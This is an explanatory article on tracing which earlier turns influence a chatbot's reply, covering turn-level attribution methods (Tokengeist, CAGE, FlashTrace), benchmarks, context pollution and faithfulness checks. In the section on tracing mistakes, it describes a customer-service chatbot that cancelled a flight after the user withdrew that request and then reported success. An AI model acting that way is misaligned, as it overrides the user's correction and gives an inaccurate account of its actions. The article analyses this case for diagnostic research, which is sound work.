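Diffuse influences such as tone are harder to measure. Suppose a chatbot opens its reply with "You're going to love this one!" after twenty chatty messages, any eleven of which would have been enough to set the tone. Removing one message changes nothing, so every leave-one-out score is zero. A message becomes decisive only after nine others are removed, so each has a degree of responsibility of 1/10. Chockler and Halpern note that people would call the cause in the 11–0 vote somewhat "diffuse", and the same description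 fits here.

In such cases, the number of turns may matter more than their identity. Naudot and colleagues describe scores for this situation, which measure the average effect of adding one more unit regardless of which one it is:

effect of the c-th turn = average gain over all sets of c turns − average gain over all sets of c − 1 turns

To apply this to the chatty reply, one could remove random sets of five, ten and fifteen messages and measure the log-probability of the opening sentence each time. If the log-probability depends on how many messages are missing and hardly on which ones, the influence is diffuse. If sets of the same size give very different results, particular turns matter and the search for them should continue. The average alone can't settle this, because in the dessert conversation it would hide the difference between turn C and the rest.

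*What if LLMs Ate Their Words* reports that the effects of a model's earlier replies are both selective, meaning they vary by turn, and distributed across the conversation.

Removing fifteen messages also makes the conversation much shorter, and a model may be more formal at the start of a conversation than later. To separate the effect of tone from that of length, one can rewrite the messages in plain language and keep their content. If the cheerful opening becomes improbable with the plain version, it depended on how the user had been writing throughout.

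## How much do replies in real conversations depend on earlier turns?

Removal tests explain one reply at a time, so they don't show how often earlier turns matter in ordinary use. Measuring that requires deciding what to count: user messages that refer to earlier turns, replies that change when the history is missing, or replies that get better or worse without it. These often don't occur together.

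One of the real conversations in *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* begins with "Describe an unmade Christopher Nolan film", followed by "Outline an unmade Wes Anderson film". The second message makes sense alone, but the chatbot might still copy the layout of its first answer. Its reply would then depend on the history, though a reader might like it just as well with another layout. The user's next message was only a name, "Ken Rafinan", which nobody could answer sensibly without the earlier messages.

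### How often users refer back

That study used 200 conversations from WildChat and 150 from ShareLM, both public collections. Each conversation had 5 to 10 rounds, where a round is a user message and its reply. The researchers selected mostly English conversations that contained at least one keyword from fields such as coding, mathematics, business or creative writing. The percentages therefore describe fairly long conversations on these subjects, not chatbot use in general.

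GPT-5 sorted every user message after the first into one of three classes. A "new ask" had to be fully understandable without the earlier conversation, so messages with an unexplained "it", corrections such as "X is not right" and fragments such as "Really?" did not qualify. The other two classes were follow-ups with concrete feedback ("Use Python instead of Java") and follow-ups without it ("Reflect on your response"). New asks made up 36.4 per cent of the messages. Nearly two-thirds referred back in some way: 30.5 per cent were follow-ups with feedback and 33.1 per cent were follow-ups without it.

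The researchers also measured how far back users refer. They had Claude Haiku 4.5 list the earlier messages and replies that each user message in 150 WildChat conversations referred to, and how many rounds back they were. In 40 per cent of cases, the message referred to nothing earlier than the preceding round. By this count, the other 60 per cent referred at least partly to something further back. That share may be so large because the model was told to list every turn that a message "references, responds to, or builds on", and in a long conversation about one computer program, almost every message builds on the first.

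The researchers manually read 50 conversations and found three common patterns. Some users sent loosely related requests, some improved one piece of work step by step, and some pasted in a long text and then asked questions about it. In the third pattern, every later reply may depend on the first turn, so an attribution method that favours recent turns would repeatedly miss the main source.

### What happens when part of the history is missing

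Qwen3-4B, a DeepSeek-R1 model with 8 billion parameters, GPT-OSS-20B and GPT-5.2 each wrote new replies to the users' messages, once with the full history and once with each of four reduced versions. GPT-5 then compared each reduced-history reply with the full-history reply and judged which answered the message better and which stayed more on topic, with ties allowed. One of the researchers checked 80 of these judgements and agreed with 74 on quality and 75 on staying on topic.

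| What the model received besides the latest message | Models that did comparably on quality | Models that did comparably on staying on topic |
|---|---|---|
| All user messages, with a one-sentence summary of each reply | 3 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| The preceding round only | 3 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| All user messages, with a placeholder for each reply | 1 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| Nothing | 0 of 4 | 0 of 4 |

"Comparably" here covers cases where the model did better with the reduced history, where the difference was not statistically significant, or where the confidence intervals for the two win rates were up to ten percentage points apart. A model could therefore do noticeably worse with less history and still count as comparable.

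The preceding round was often enough even though most messages referred further back, perhaps because that round already contained what the model needed. After a user has asked for six changes to a program, for example, the latest reply usually contains the whole current version.

In this test, the replies in the history came from the original chatbots, so the four models were continuing conversations that other models had begun. When the researchers gave each model its own earlier replies instead, the models often did about as well without those replies as with the full history. The DeepSeek model and GPT-OSS-20B did better without them.

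Research on conversational question answering, some of it from 2019, had already found that only some earlier turns help to answer a question and that irrelevant ones can make the answer worse. But it used conversations between people, whose turns are much shorter and contain fewer errors than a chatbot's replies.

References to earlier turns give some indication of whether the history is useful. The researchers checked this in Qwen3-4B and GPT-5.2, the two models that did worse overall without the earlier replies. On new requests, both models did about as well without the earlier replies. On follow-ups, the version without them won only about 40 per cent of comparisons for Qwen3-4B and 30 per cent for GPT-5.2.

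Many follow-ups are specific enough for the model to answer without its earlier replies. If a user writes "Use Python instead of Java", the model can write a new program from the original request. But when one user asked for a list of references and then complained, "The second one is not working", the model needed its earlier reply, because only that reply contained the list. A program trained to predict, from the message and the history, when GPT-5 would rate the full-history reply higher had an F1 score of only 0.61 out of 1, so the need for history is hard to predict.

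These win rates don't measure how much a reply changed, because two replies can tie when they are nearly identical or when they are very different but equally good. The clearest sign of change in the study is that summaries made the median reply about 25 per cent shorter. Generating a second reply without the history and comparing the words wouldn't reliably measure the history's effect either, because a chatbot that samples its words at random produces different replies even from the same history. A better measure would be how much the log-probability of the recorded reply falls when the history is missing. The study doesn't include this measure, so its percentages can't be used to estimate how often history influences replies.

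### When earlier replies make the next one worse

In one conversation, a user asked for a research paper on novels narrated by children. Qwen3-4B included *The Bell Jar* and *The Handmaid's Tale*, both of which have adult narrators. The user then supplied a different text, which mentioned neither book, and asked for an abstract. The model listed the same two novels again. With its earlier replies removed, the model wrote an abstract that didn't mention either novel.

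The study calls such cases context pollution, meaning that errors, inventions or habits of style pass from earlier replies into later ones. Claude Haiku 4.5 checked 729 replies by GPT-5.2 for it and flagged 14.3 per cent, with at least one flagged reply in 59 of the 150 conversations. In the most common type, GPT-5.2 followed an assumption or a task from an earlier reply and ignored part of the user's new instruction.

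For replies with the three most common types of pollution, the researchers tested whether the length of the history alone was the cause. They replaced all earlier assistant turns with unrelated Wikipedia passages or random code of the same length and had GPT-5.2 answer again. Claude Haiku 4.5 found no pollution in any of the new replies.

This is good evidence that length alone doesn't cause the problem, but the perfect result is less impressive than it looks. Pollution means carrying something over from an earlier reply, and random Wikipedia passages contain little that could plausibly carry over. The model might also have made some of the original mistakes without seeing its earlier replies. To attribute a particular mistake to those replies, one would want to know whether it became less probable, not only whether a judge still classed it as pollution.

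### Standalone questions that get different answers

Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *KnowMT-Bench*, separated references from changes more cleanly. They collected 801 questions about medicine, finance and law that a model can answer without any history, and wrote one to four questions to come before each one. One sequence covers how vehicle taxation developed in the United Kingdom, then the current rules, and finally which two additional documents are needed to tax a vehicle in Northern Ireland. Each model answered the final question once alone and once after answering the earlier questions itself.

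The researchers scored the facts in the final answers against reference answers using F1. With the conversation history included, the score fell for 12 of 13 models, and the drop was statistically significant for nine. It fell from 24.3 to 19.5 out of 100 for DeepSeek-V3, from 29.0 to 28.1 for GPT-4o, and from 28.2 to 27.9 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Most models also used more words per correct fact. So a question that doesn't refer to earlier turns can still get a different and slightly worse answer because of them.

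To look for the cause inside the models, Chen and colleagues combined attention weights with gradients. Their score for token j of the input is

I(j) = (1/Z) × the sum over layers, heads and answer tokens t of A(t, j) · sign(G(t, j))

A(t, j) is the attention weight on token j at answer token t. G(t, j) is the gradient of the whole final answer's log-probability with respect to that weight, and "sign" replaces it with +1 or −1. The sum covers only answer tokens that state useful facts, and Z is the number of those tokens times the number of layers times the number of heads. Suppose there is one such token and one layer with two heads. The first head puts a weight of 0.3 on token j with a positive gradient, and the second puts a weight of 0.1 on it with a negative gradient. Token j's score is (0.3 − 0.1)/2 = 0.1.

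A token's score is positive if more attention to it would, on balance, make the answer more probable, and negative if it would make the answer less probable. The average score across all tokens in the history was −0.0025 for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and −0.0029 for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Chen and colleagues conclude that the history acts as noise and counteracts the helpful parts of the answer.

These averages are weak evidence for that conclusion. Because the score uses only the sign of the gradient, a large attention weight counts in full even when it has almost no effect. Attention sinks have such weights, and the first token of the conversation, which belongs to the history, is often a sink. If that token received 80 per cent of the attention, always with a tiny negative gradient, a history of 320 tokens would average −0.8/320 = −0.0025 even if all the other tokens scored zero.

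The formula also limits the average over n tokens to 1/n in size, as with any mean of attention weights, so a history of more than 400 tokens couldn't average −0.0025 even if every gradient were negative. Each earlier reply in these conversations could be up to 1,024 tokens long, so the averages must depend heavily on short histories or on some scaling that the formula leaves out.

The same study's more convincing evidence comes from changing the history. For 100 finance questions, the researchers replaced Qwen-2.5-7B's earlier replies with correct answers they had researched by hand. The model then did better on the final question than it had with its own replies or with no history. They also took 85 questions that GPT-4o answered well with no history and altered the turn before each one. Correct but unrelated information did the least harm, unrelated errors did more, and errors about the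 same subject did the most. Earlier turns can therefore help or harm an answer depending on what they contain, and an average over the whole history hides this.

### How an early wrong assumption persists

*LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban, Hayashi and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known experiment on early mistakes, and it uses simulated conversations. The researchers split complete instructions from existing tests into pieces called shards. A small model played the user and revealed at most one shard per turn. In one example, the first message is a question about how long it will be until Jay is ready for a snowball fight. Later messages add that he makes 20 snowballs an hour, he wants 60, and 2 melt every 15 minutes.

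The correct answer is five hours, because Jay makes 20 an hour and loses 8. A model that replies before the melting is mentioned would probably answer three hours. When the last message arrives, the model has to change that answer, even though its earlier reply is still in the input.

Laban and colleagues ran more than 200,000 simulated conversations with 15 models on six kinds of task, including writing code, database queries and summaries. Average performance was 90 per cent when the model received the whole instruction at once and 65 per cent when it arrived in pieces. In their abstract, they report an average drop of 39 per cent, which presumably averages the relative losses differently. The models had several chances to succeed, because a conversation ended as soon as one of their answers was correct.

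Most of the loss came from unreliability, which the researchers define as the gap between a model's best and worst attempts at the same task. The models' best attempts became only slightly worse. The models tended to fill in missing details with assumptions and propose complete solutions too early, then relied on those solutions too much.

These numbers don't measure how often such failures occur in real use. Every simulated instruction was incomplete at first, whereas more than a third of the later messages in the real conversations were complete requests. Laban and colleagues say their conversations aren't representative, but argue that the losses are probably larger in practice because their simulated user always eventually supplied all the necessary information.

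Researchers disagree about the cause. In *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) blame a gap between what users intend and what models take them to mean, rather than a lack of model ability. They report that a method based on this view considerably reduces the loss.

The original comparison also doesn't separate the effect of the model's earlier replies from the effect of receiving the facts gradually. *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* tested this on 103 of the divided mathematics problems. Accuracy partly recovered when the models no longer saw their earlier replies. In some of the recovered cases, a detail the model invented early on had led to the wrong answer several turns later.

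*What if LLMs Ate Their Words* repeated the comparison on five models, including the newer GPT-5.6 Luna and Grok 4.5. The loss still occurs, but its size depends on the task and the model, and models that do better with complete instructions aren't necessarily more robust. Of the 2,989 pairs of an instruction and a model with valid scores for both versions, 977 (33 per cent) had a clearly worse result when the instruction came in pieces. "Clearly worse" means that a correct answer became wrong or, on tasks without right and wrong answers, that the score fell by at least 0.10 on a scale from 0 to 1.

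The researchers then kept the recorded user messages but replaced every earlier reply with the word "Acknowledged". The final score rose by 0.027 on average. In a smaller set of 264 conversations, it rose by 0.069 with a single "Acknowledged" and by 0.068 when they repeated the word to match the length of each original reply. The content of the earlier replies therefore hurt the score somewhat, and a shorter history doesn't explain the improvement. But the average gain of 0.027 is small, which suggests that earlier replies help in some conversations and hurt in others.

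Results from replacing one earlier reply at a time support this. The researchers chose 237 conversations in which the result had become worse. In 63.7 per cent of them, at least one replacement improved the final score. Most replacements left the score unchanged.

The 63.7 per cent figure probably overstates how often a single reply is to blame. All the selected conversations had gone wrong, and the researchers tried about six replacements in each, so even an arbitrary change had several chances to improve the result. A reply can also affect the model's answer without changing the score. For example, if the model answers "three hours" in one version and "four hours" in the other, and both are wrong, they get the same score.

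## What happens when the chatbot's own earlier replies carried the information forward?

Earlier replies can also affect a later one by passing on something the user said. Suppose the user mentions the nut allergy only in turn A, and the chatbot answers, "Noted, I'll keep everything nut-free." The user then asks for a dessert. In this invented example, deleting turn A alone lowers the log-probability of "made without nuts" by 0.2, deleting the chatbot's answer alone lowers it by 0.3, and deleting both lowers it by 3.

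The same pattern appeared when the user stated the allergy twice, in turns A and B. Those two statements were independent, but the chatbot would be very unlikely to have promised to avoid nuts without turn A. If we delete turn A and let the chatbot write its answer again, the promise presumably disappears, and the log-probability falls by about 3 instead of 0.2.

### A refund claim and its sources

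Tang and colleagues give a longer example, in which a customer talks to an airline's chatbot. In turn 28, the chatbot writes "your travel insurance will provide a full refund". It had concluded in turn 24 that the customer was eligible, because the customer had given a health reason in turn 23 and the booking record that a tool returned in turn 9 had an entry for insurance. The chatbot could look up that record because the customer had supplied a user ID in turn 3.

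Flat attribution, which scores the whole transcript in one pass, gave its highest score to turn 27. That turn confirms the cancellation and contains nothing about insurance, so reading it wouldn't help anyone judge whether the refund claim was right. The result did not include turns 23 and 3.

Tang and colleagues call this failure provenance collapse. In their explanation, turn 24 already contains the conclusion, so the model doesn't need to attend much to the original facts when it writes turn 28. A high score for turn 24 would fit this explanation and would be correct as a measure of direct influence. The high score for turn 27 is a worse error, since that turn doesn't even restate the conclusion.

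### Tracing the claim back turn by turn

Tokengeist, their remedy, applies an ordinary attribution method repeatedly:

1. It takes all the turns before the target and scores their sentences for influence on the target span. Each turn gets the score of its best sentence.
2. It keeps the three turns with the highest scores.
3. If one of these is a user message or the system prompt, it records that turn as a source and stops there.
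4. If one is a tool result, it links the result to the assistant turn that made the call and continues from that turn. This link needs no scoring, because the call certainly produced the result.
5. If one is an assistant turn, it makes that turn the new target and starts again from step 1, using only the turns before it.
6. After at most eight steps back, it prunes the graph. At each turn, it keeps only links that score at least 85 per cent as much as the strongest one.

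Suppose the three candidates at some turn score 0.12, 0.11 and 0.05. The cut-off is 0.85 × 0.12 = 0.102, so only the first two links stay. A fixed cut-off would work badly because attention scores are small and vary from one part of the graph to another. If two paths lead to the same turn, the graph contains that turn once, with a link from each path.

Pruning mattered more than the number of candidates. On conversations set aside for choosing the settings, following a second candidate at each step raised link accuracy by about one point out of 100, and a third added almost nothing. Without pruning, following three candidates instead of one lowered link accuracy from 72.9 to 49.0.

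From the second step onwards, the target is a whole assistant turn rather than just the sentence that mattered. If turn 24 had also answered a question about luggage, the trace could lead back to that question. This is probably a minor problem when the chatbot writes short turns between tool calls, but many chatbots write replies of several paragraphs.

### How the benchmark defines a correct trace

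To test Tokengeist, Tang and colleagues built MTCABench, which contains 3,970 target spans from 685 conversations in which a chatbot uses tools. ConFETTI supplied 109 of the conversations, on subjects such as banking, travel and insurance. TauBench supplied the other 576, all about airline or retail customer service. The longest path from a target to a source averages 3.6 steps in ConFETTI and 6.9 in TauBench. A few paths have as many as 17 steps, so the eight-step limit can cut the longest ones short.

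GPT-5.4 chose the target spans, preferring specific facts such as dates, amounts and ID numbers. Four models, including GPT-5.4, then independently drew a dependency graph for each span. A program generally selected a graph whose turns exactly matched those in at least one other model's graph. For 52 disputed or borderline spans, one of the researchers chose the graph without knowing which model had drawn it.

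Three of the researchers also reviewed 100 of GPT-5.4's graphs and judged 95 per cent of them correct or only slightly flawed. However, they reviewed GPT-5.4's first attempts, not the final selection, and no person drew a graph from scratch. Nearly 19 per cent of GPT-5.4's graphs had formal errors, such as a quotation that didn't occur in the cited turn. The released graphs have no such errors, but they could still be wrong in other ways.

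The models' instructions also limit what the benchmark can test. They exclude messages that state only a general goal, such as "I need to update my address". They also treat claims about company policy as untraceable, because the recorded conversations don't include the policy. The benchmark therefore provides little evidence about whether Tokengeist can detect the influence of an operator's instructions.

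Two of its measures are edge F1, which scores the links between turns, and source recall, which is the share of original sources the method finds, regardless of how it reaches them.

If we simplify the airline's lookup to a single tool call in turn 8, the correct graph has five links: 28 to 24, 24 to 23, 24 to 9, 9 to 8, and 8 to 3. The original sources are turns 23 and 3. Suppose a method returns only the links 28 to 24 and 28 to 23. One of its two links is correct, and it found one of the five correct links, so

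edge F1 = 2 × (1/2 × 1/5) / (1/2 + 1/5) = 0.29

Source recall is 1/2, because the method found turn 23, even though it linked it to the wrong turn.

Turn 9 doesn't count as an original source, because every tool result leads back to a call. But someone verifying the insurance would need turn 9, since turn 3 contains only an ID. A complete list of original sources can therefore omit the most useful turn, so software should also display the path from those sources to the reply.

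### Flat and recursive results

The table gives results for TauBench, averaged over four open models with roughly 4 to 8 billion parameters. All scores are out of 100.

| Scoring method | Source recall, flat | Source recall, recursive | Edge F1, flat | Edge F1, recursive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average attention | 15.4 | 86.9 | 18.8 | 52.5 |
| AT2 | 19.9 | 86.2 | 18.1 | 54.5 |
| AttnTrace | 28.1 | 64.8 | 11.8 | 20.8 |
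| ContextCite | 24.0 | 78.2 | 17.1 | 48.6 |
| Text similarity | 39.8 | 76.5 | 10.3 | 14.7 |

Recursion helped every method on both collections. On ConFETTI, where the paths are shorter, it raised source recall with average attention from 33.7 to 91.9 and edge F1 from 38.4 to 70.3.

Flat attribution gets low edge F1 scores partly because it can return only links from the target itself. If the correct graph is a straight chain of seven links, it can find at most the first one, which limits its edge F1 to 25 out of 100 even with perfect scoring.

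Source recall is fairer in this respect, because flat attribution can select any earlier turn. But it doesn't penalise wrongly selected turns, so a program that returned the system prompt and every earlier user message would score 100. Tokengeist also has more chances to find a source, because its graphs for TauBench contained about 18 turns on average, apparently before pruning, while flat attribution returns at most three.

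Node F1 measures whether a method found the right turns and penalises extra ones. With average attention on TauBench, recursion raised the score from 22 to 69, so the improvement doesn't come only from returning more turns.

Linking tool results to their calls is much simpler than tracing every assistant turn, so Tang and colleagues tested the links alone. Adding them to flat average attention raised edge F1 on TauBench from 18.8 to 30.4, about a third of the total gain. On ConFETTI, the links accounted for more than half of the gain. Source recall on TauBench rose only from 15.4 to 16.2, so almost all of the improvement in finding original sources came from tracing the assistant turns.

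### Number of steps or distance?

Sources that are many steps from the target also tend to be many turns back, and models often make poor use of distant text. To separate the effect of steps from the effect of turns, the researchers grouped the sources by both. The table shows the percentage of sources that average attention found on TauBench, first flat and then with recursion. It omits one group that the researchers consider too small to interpret.

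| Steps from the target | 1–4 turns back | 5–9 turns back | 10 or more turns back |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 59.1 → 76.0 | 26.2 → 86.1 | 18.6 → 92.8 |
| 2–3 | 21.0 → 66.7 | 10.5 → 73.0 | 3.7 → 91.2 |
| 4 or more | – | 6.0 → 87.6 | 0.4 → 95.6 |

Among sources at most four turns back, flat attribution found 59.1 per cent of those one step away and 21.0 per cent of those two or three steps away. Distance in turns can hardly explain this difference, which supports the idea that intermediate turns hide the original source.

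But distance matters about as much in this table. Among sources one step away, the share found falls from 59.1 to 18.6 per cent as the distance grows. Tang and colleagues conclude that the number of steps matters far more, but they rely on the group that they consider too small. The ConFETTI results support their conclusion somewhat more. There, the share falls from 65.0 to 29.9 per cent as the number of steps increases, and from 65.0 to 31.8 per cent as the distance grows.

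Tokengeist's first step is the same as flat attribution, so it must have reached the additional direct sources in the first row through other turns. Recursion therefore seems to overcome distance as well as intermediate steps, by replacing one long search with several short ones.

It also found distant sources more often than close ones. This may be because most traces end near the start of the conversation, where customers give their names and ID numbers. If so, some of its success comes from the usual order of customer-service conversations.

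### Where the information came from and what caused the reply

The text-similarity method uses a small separate model to score each sentence by how close its meaning is to the target span, so its scores don't depend on how the attributing model processes the conversation. With recursion, it still reached a source recall of 76.5 on TauBench and 80.7 on ConFETTI, compared with 86.9 and 91.9 for average attention. High source recall is therefore weak evidence that a method measures influence inside the model.

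Text similarity scored much lower than attention on edge F1 (14.7 against 52.5 on TauBench). It often found the original message but missed the turns in between. ContextCite, which measures how the model's response changes when parts of the input are removed, scored much closer to attention. Finding the intermediate links therefore seems to require a method that uses the model's own behaviour, but not necessarily its attention weights.

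Even these links were judged correct only by other language models that read the finished transcript. A careful reader can work out that the refund claim depends on the health reason and the insurance record, but not whether the chatbot used turn 24 when it wrote turn 28, since it could have taken the insurance information directly from turn 9. MTCABench therefore tests the ability to find where information came from, and Tang and colleagues acknowledge that their metrics measure agreement with the annotations, not with the causes inside the model.

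A causal test would change the health reason in turn 23, let the chatbot rewrite the following turns, and check whether it still promises a refund. If turn 24 stayed as recorded, the chatbot might repeat its conclusion even though the reason for it was gone.

It is also unclear how well the results apply to chat without tools, a question Tang and colleagues leave for future work. In MTCABench, long paths almost always pass through tool calls, and many of the targets are exact values that a tool returned. A chatbot without tools is more likely to pass on information by paraphrasing it or gradually revising a text. The method could work there too, because most of the gain in source recall came from tracing assistant turns. But a user's preference that is reworded over several long replies is harder to trace than a booking number.

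### When a different model wrote the conversation

Tokengeist needs only a transcript, so it can use an open model to explain a conversation with a commercial chatbot. In TauBench, GPT-4.1 wrote the assistant turns, but the attention weights came from Llama and three other open models.

To test whether this mismatch explained their results, Tang and colleagues had Llama and Qwen write the assistant turns themselves, keeping the user messages and tool results from the original conversations. A recorded tool result makes sense only after a call equivalent to the original, so each model had several attempts to produce one. The models succeeded for 44 to 51 per cent of the calls, and the researchers kept the original turns where they failed. They then scored only spans for which the model had written every assistant turn on the path.

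Recursion helped here as well, raising source recall on TauBench from 31.3 to 89.3 for Llama and from 27.0 to 90.8 for Qwen. The remaining spans had shorter paths than average, which may partly explain why the flat scores are higher than before. The comparison shows that recursion's advantage doesn't depend on a mismatch between reader and writer, though it can't establish whether Llama's attention resembles GPT-4.1's.

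The researchers also compared Llama's attention weights when it wrote 36 turns with its weights when it read the finished transcript, and found them practically identical. But when they left out the system prompt that Llama had received while writing, the three highest-scoring turns stayed the same for at most 8.3 per cent of the turns in either collection.

Outsiders who want to explain a commercial chatbot's reply often have neither the model nor the operator's system prompt. The result comes from a small number of turns, but it suggests that a missing system prompt can change an attribution considerably, even with the right model.

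### Tracing a mistake

MTCABench includes 108 spans that are wrong or unsupported. In one conversation, the user asked the chatbot to cancel a flight and a hotel, then corrected the request to only the hotel. The chatbot cancelled the flight anyway and reported in turn 9 that it had succeeded. The correct trace for that report leads to the original request in turn 0, because the chatbot followed that request. The correction in turn 2 is not a source, although the chatbot should have followed it.

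With average attention, recursion raised the F1 score for finding the sources of such errors from 0.155 to 0.657. The score for finding the information that would have corrected them did not improve, going from 0.296 to 0.281. So a trace can help a developer find where a wrong value entered the conversation, but the developer still has to look for the instruction the chatbot ignored.

Some wrong statements have no source in the conversation because the chatbot invented them. Tokengeist isn't designed to report this. By default it discards no turn for having a low score, and the strongest link always survives pruning, so the trace will normally end at a user message or the system prompt. If the chatbot had invented the customer's insurance in an early reply, the trace could pass through that reply and wrongly identify the customer's first message as the source. A display that allowed assistant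 turns to be sources would be more accurate in such cases, but it would need a way to recognise invented statements.

### Following influence through generated reasoning

The same problem occurs within a single reply if the model writes out its reasoning before it answers. Pan, Liu and colleagues measured it in *Towards Long-Horizon Interpretability* (2026), using questions that required a model to find several facts in a long text. When Qwen-3 8B answered directly, an existing attribution method placed 26 per cent of the relevant input tokens among its top-scoring tenth. When the model reasoned first, the method gave most of the credit to the reasoning and the share fell below 10 per cent, even though the answers were correct in both cases.

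Pan and colleagues propose a method called FlashTrace to pass this credit back to the input. Chase Walker and Rickard Ewetz had proposed CAGE for the same purpose in *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (December 2025). Both methods calculate shares of influence, whereas Tokengeist selects a path.

Suppose the model receives turn A, about the allergy, and turn C, the request for a dessert. It first reasons "the user can't eat nuts" and then writes "made without nuts". In this invented example, the reply gets 0.1 of its influence directly from turn A, 0.3 from turn C and 0.6 from the reasoning. The reasoning gets 0.9 from turn A and 0.1 from turn C. Passing the reasoning's share back gives

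turn A: 0.1 + 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.64

turn C: 0.3 + 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.36

The direct scores alone would rank turn C first. With the same numbers, Tokengeist's cut-off would be 0.85 × 0.6 = 0.51, so it would keep only the link to the reasoning and then link the reasoning only to turn A. The resulting path is easy to read but omits turn C, despite its share of 0.36.

### Adding up all paths with CAGE

CAGE first scores how much every generated token or sentence depends on everything before it. It changes negative scores to zero and divides the scores for each generated unit by their sum, so that they add up to one. If M is the table of these scores, with one row for each unit and zeros in the rows for the prompt, the total influence is

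M + M² + M³ + … = M(I − M)⁻¹

M contains the direct influence, M² the influence through one intermediate unit, M³ the influence through two, and so on. I is the identity matrix, which has ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The sum always ends because a unit can depend only on earlier ones.

Walker and Ewetz tested CAGE on school mathematics problems with irrelevant sentences inserted. They counted a relevant sentence as covered if its share of the credit was between 0.5 and 1.5 times an equal share. CAGE raised this coverage by an average of 40 per cent relative to direct scores. For example, coverage rose from 0.262 to 0.437 with Llama 8B when the scores came from removing sentences.

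That measure assumes that every relevant sentence deserves roughly the same credit, which may not match how the model used them. The researchers also deleted the highest-scoring sentences and measured how quickly the original output became improbable. CAGE did better in all 120 comparisons, across three datasets, four models and five scoring methods. The average improvement was smaller, at 11 to 16 per cent, but the deletion test is better evidence that following the intermediate text identifies what the model depends on.

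Because CAGE normalises each row to add up to one, it assigns all the influence on a generated sentence to earlier text and none to what the model learned in training. It also discards evidence against a statement. When Walker and Ewetz allowed negative scores and dropped the normalisation, the values grew out of control along the paths and sometimes changed sign from step to step. They describe the graph as a structured abstraction rather than a direct account of the model's calculations.

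### Treating the reasoning as one block with FlashTrace

FlashTrace avoids a separate analysis for every reasoning token. Within an attention head, the contribution of source token j to the target position t is the attention weight α(t, j) multiplied by a vector vⱼ. The vector is the same for every target position, so the contribution to a whole span is

Zⱼ = vⱼ × Σₜ α(t, j)

The program only has to add up the weights and multiply once per source token. It then compares Zⱼ with Y, the sum of the model's internal values over the target span:

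score(j) = max(0, ‖Y‖ − ‖Y − Zⱼ‖)

Here ‖·‖ is the sum of the absolute values of a vector's entries. If Y is (3, 1) and Zⱼ is (2, 0), the score is 4 − 2 = 2. If Zⱼ is (−1, 0), subtracting it makes Y larger, so the score is zero. An attention sink with a tiny vector should get a low score, even if its attention weight is large.

The first pass explains the answer. The second explains the reasoning as a single block, with each token weighted by its score from the first pass. For every input token, FlashTrace then multiplies the second result by the reasoning's share of the credit and adds it to the first. In the dessert example, this gives the same 0.64 and 0.36 as CAGE. With longer reasoning the results can differ, because CAGE follows every path to its end. FlashTrace could make more passes, but Pan and colleagues used only one additional pass in their experiments.

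One test of FlashTrace used synthetic texts in which one variable takes its value from another, which takes it from a third, and so on. FlashTrace ranked 51 to 76 per cent of the relevant tokens in the top tenth, depending on the version of the task. None of the other methods exceeded 26 per cent. FlashTrace's advantage was much smaller on competition mathematics, where it scored 0.348 on a deletion test (lower is better), against 0.354 for the next best method.

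The main comparisons don't include CAGE but do include an exhaustive version of FlashTrace that traces each reasoning token separately. On the same kind of deletion test with multi-step questions, where lower scores are better, the exhaustive version scored 0.116 and FlashTrace scored 0.128. Combining the tokens therefore loses some accuracy, but FlashTrace was more than 130 times as fast as the quickest alternative on outputs of 5,000 tokens. *Tracing the Evidence* (2026) found that following several steps also improves attributions for models that reason about images.

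Pan and colleagues point out that their scores measure how much of a token's information reaches the target, which is not the same as a causal effect. They use deletion tests to check that the two agree.

CAGE and FlashTrace assume a prompt followed by generated text, whereas a conversation alternates between the two. CAGE would be fairly easy to adapt, since user messages and tool results could have rows of zeros, as the prompt does. Turn 9 of the airline conversation would then count as a source of the refund claim, along with the health reason in turn 23. FlashTrace could treat all the chatbot's earlier replies as one intermediate block, but it would not show which reply carried which fact. The experiments on both methods used single requests, so the methods' performance on whole conversations is unknown.

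## How can an attribution over a long conversation be checked, and what does it cost?

An ordinary conversation has no known correct attribution to compare against, so researchers test what an attribution implies. If turn A produced the words "made without nuts", removing turn A should make those words less probable. The two standard checks of faithfulness (how well an attribution reflects what influenced the model) rely on such removals. Each removal requires another run of the model, so the checks and many of the attribution methods take a lot of computation on long conversations.

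### Removing the top-ranked turns

The first check removes the k units that a method ranks highest and measures the fall in log-probability:

drop(k) = log P(y | full conversation) − log P(y | conversation without the top k units)

A large drop counts in the method's favour. In the dessert conversation, suppose the request always stays in place and turn D is the irrelevant remark "my sister is visiting". The log-probability of "made without nuts" is 3 higher with turn A, turn B or both than with neither. One method ranks the turns A, B, D and another ranks them D, A, B.

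| Ranking | Drop for k = 1 | Drop for k = 2 | Drop for k = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, D | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| D, A, B | 0 | 0 | 3 |

The second ranking puts an irrelevant remark first, but the check detects this only at k = 2. At k = 1, at least one mention of nuts remains under either ranking, and at k = 3 the check cannot distinguish the rankings. Reporting several values of k is therefore safer, and Trinh and colleagues report one, three and five.

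### Predicting the effect of new removals

The linear datamodeling score (LDS) tests all the attribution scores, not just the highest. A program removes random sets of units and predicts each result by adding up the scores of the units that remain. It then measures the log-probability the model actually gives. The LDS is the rank correlation between the predictions and measurements, which is 1 if they have the same order and close to 0 if they are unrelated.

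Suppose a reply suggests "a lemon tart made without nuts", and a method has given a message about the allergy a score of 3, a message about liking lemon 2, and the sister's visit 0.5. Four new removals, with invented measurements, might give:

| Messages left | Sum of scores | Measured log-probability | Predicted rank | Measured rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| allergy, lemon | 5 | −2 | 1 | 1 |
| allergy, sister | 3.5 | −5 | 2 | 3 |
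| lemon, sister | 2.5 | −4 | 3 | 2 |
| sister | 0.5 | −7 | 4 | 4 |

The ranks differ by 0, 1, 1 and 0, so

LDS = 1 − 6 × (0² + 1² + 1² + 0²) / (4 × (4² − 1)) = 0.8

The method overrated the allergy relative to the lemon. Because the LDS depends only on rank order, multiplying every score by ten would not change it. The straight-line fit for the two messages about nuts was wrong by 1 in all eight combinations, but its rank correlation with the true values was still 0.81. A high LDS therefore doesn't prove that a score of 3 means a change of 3.

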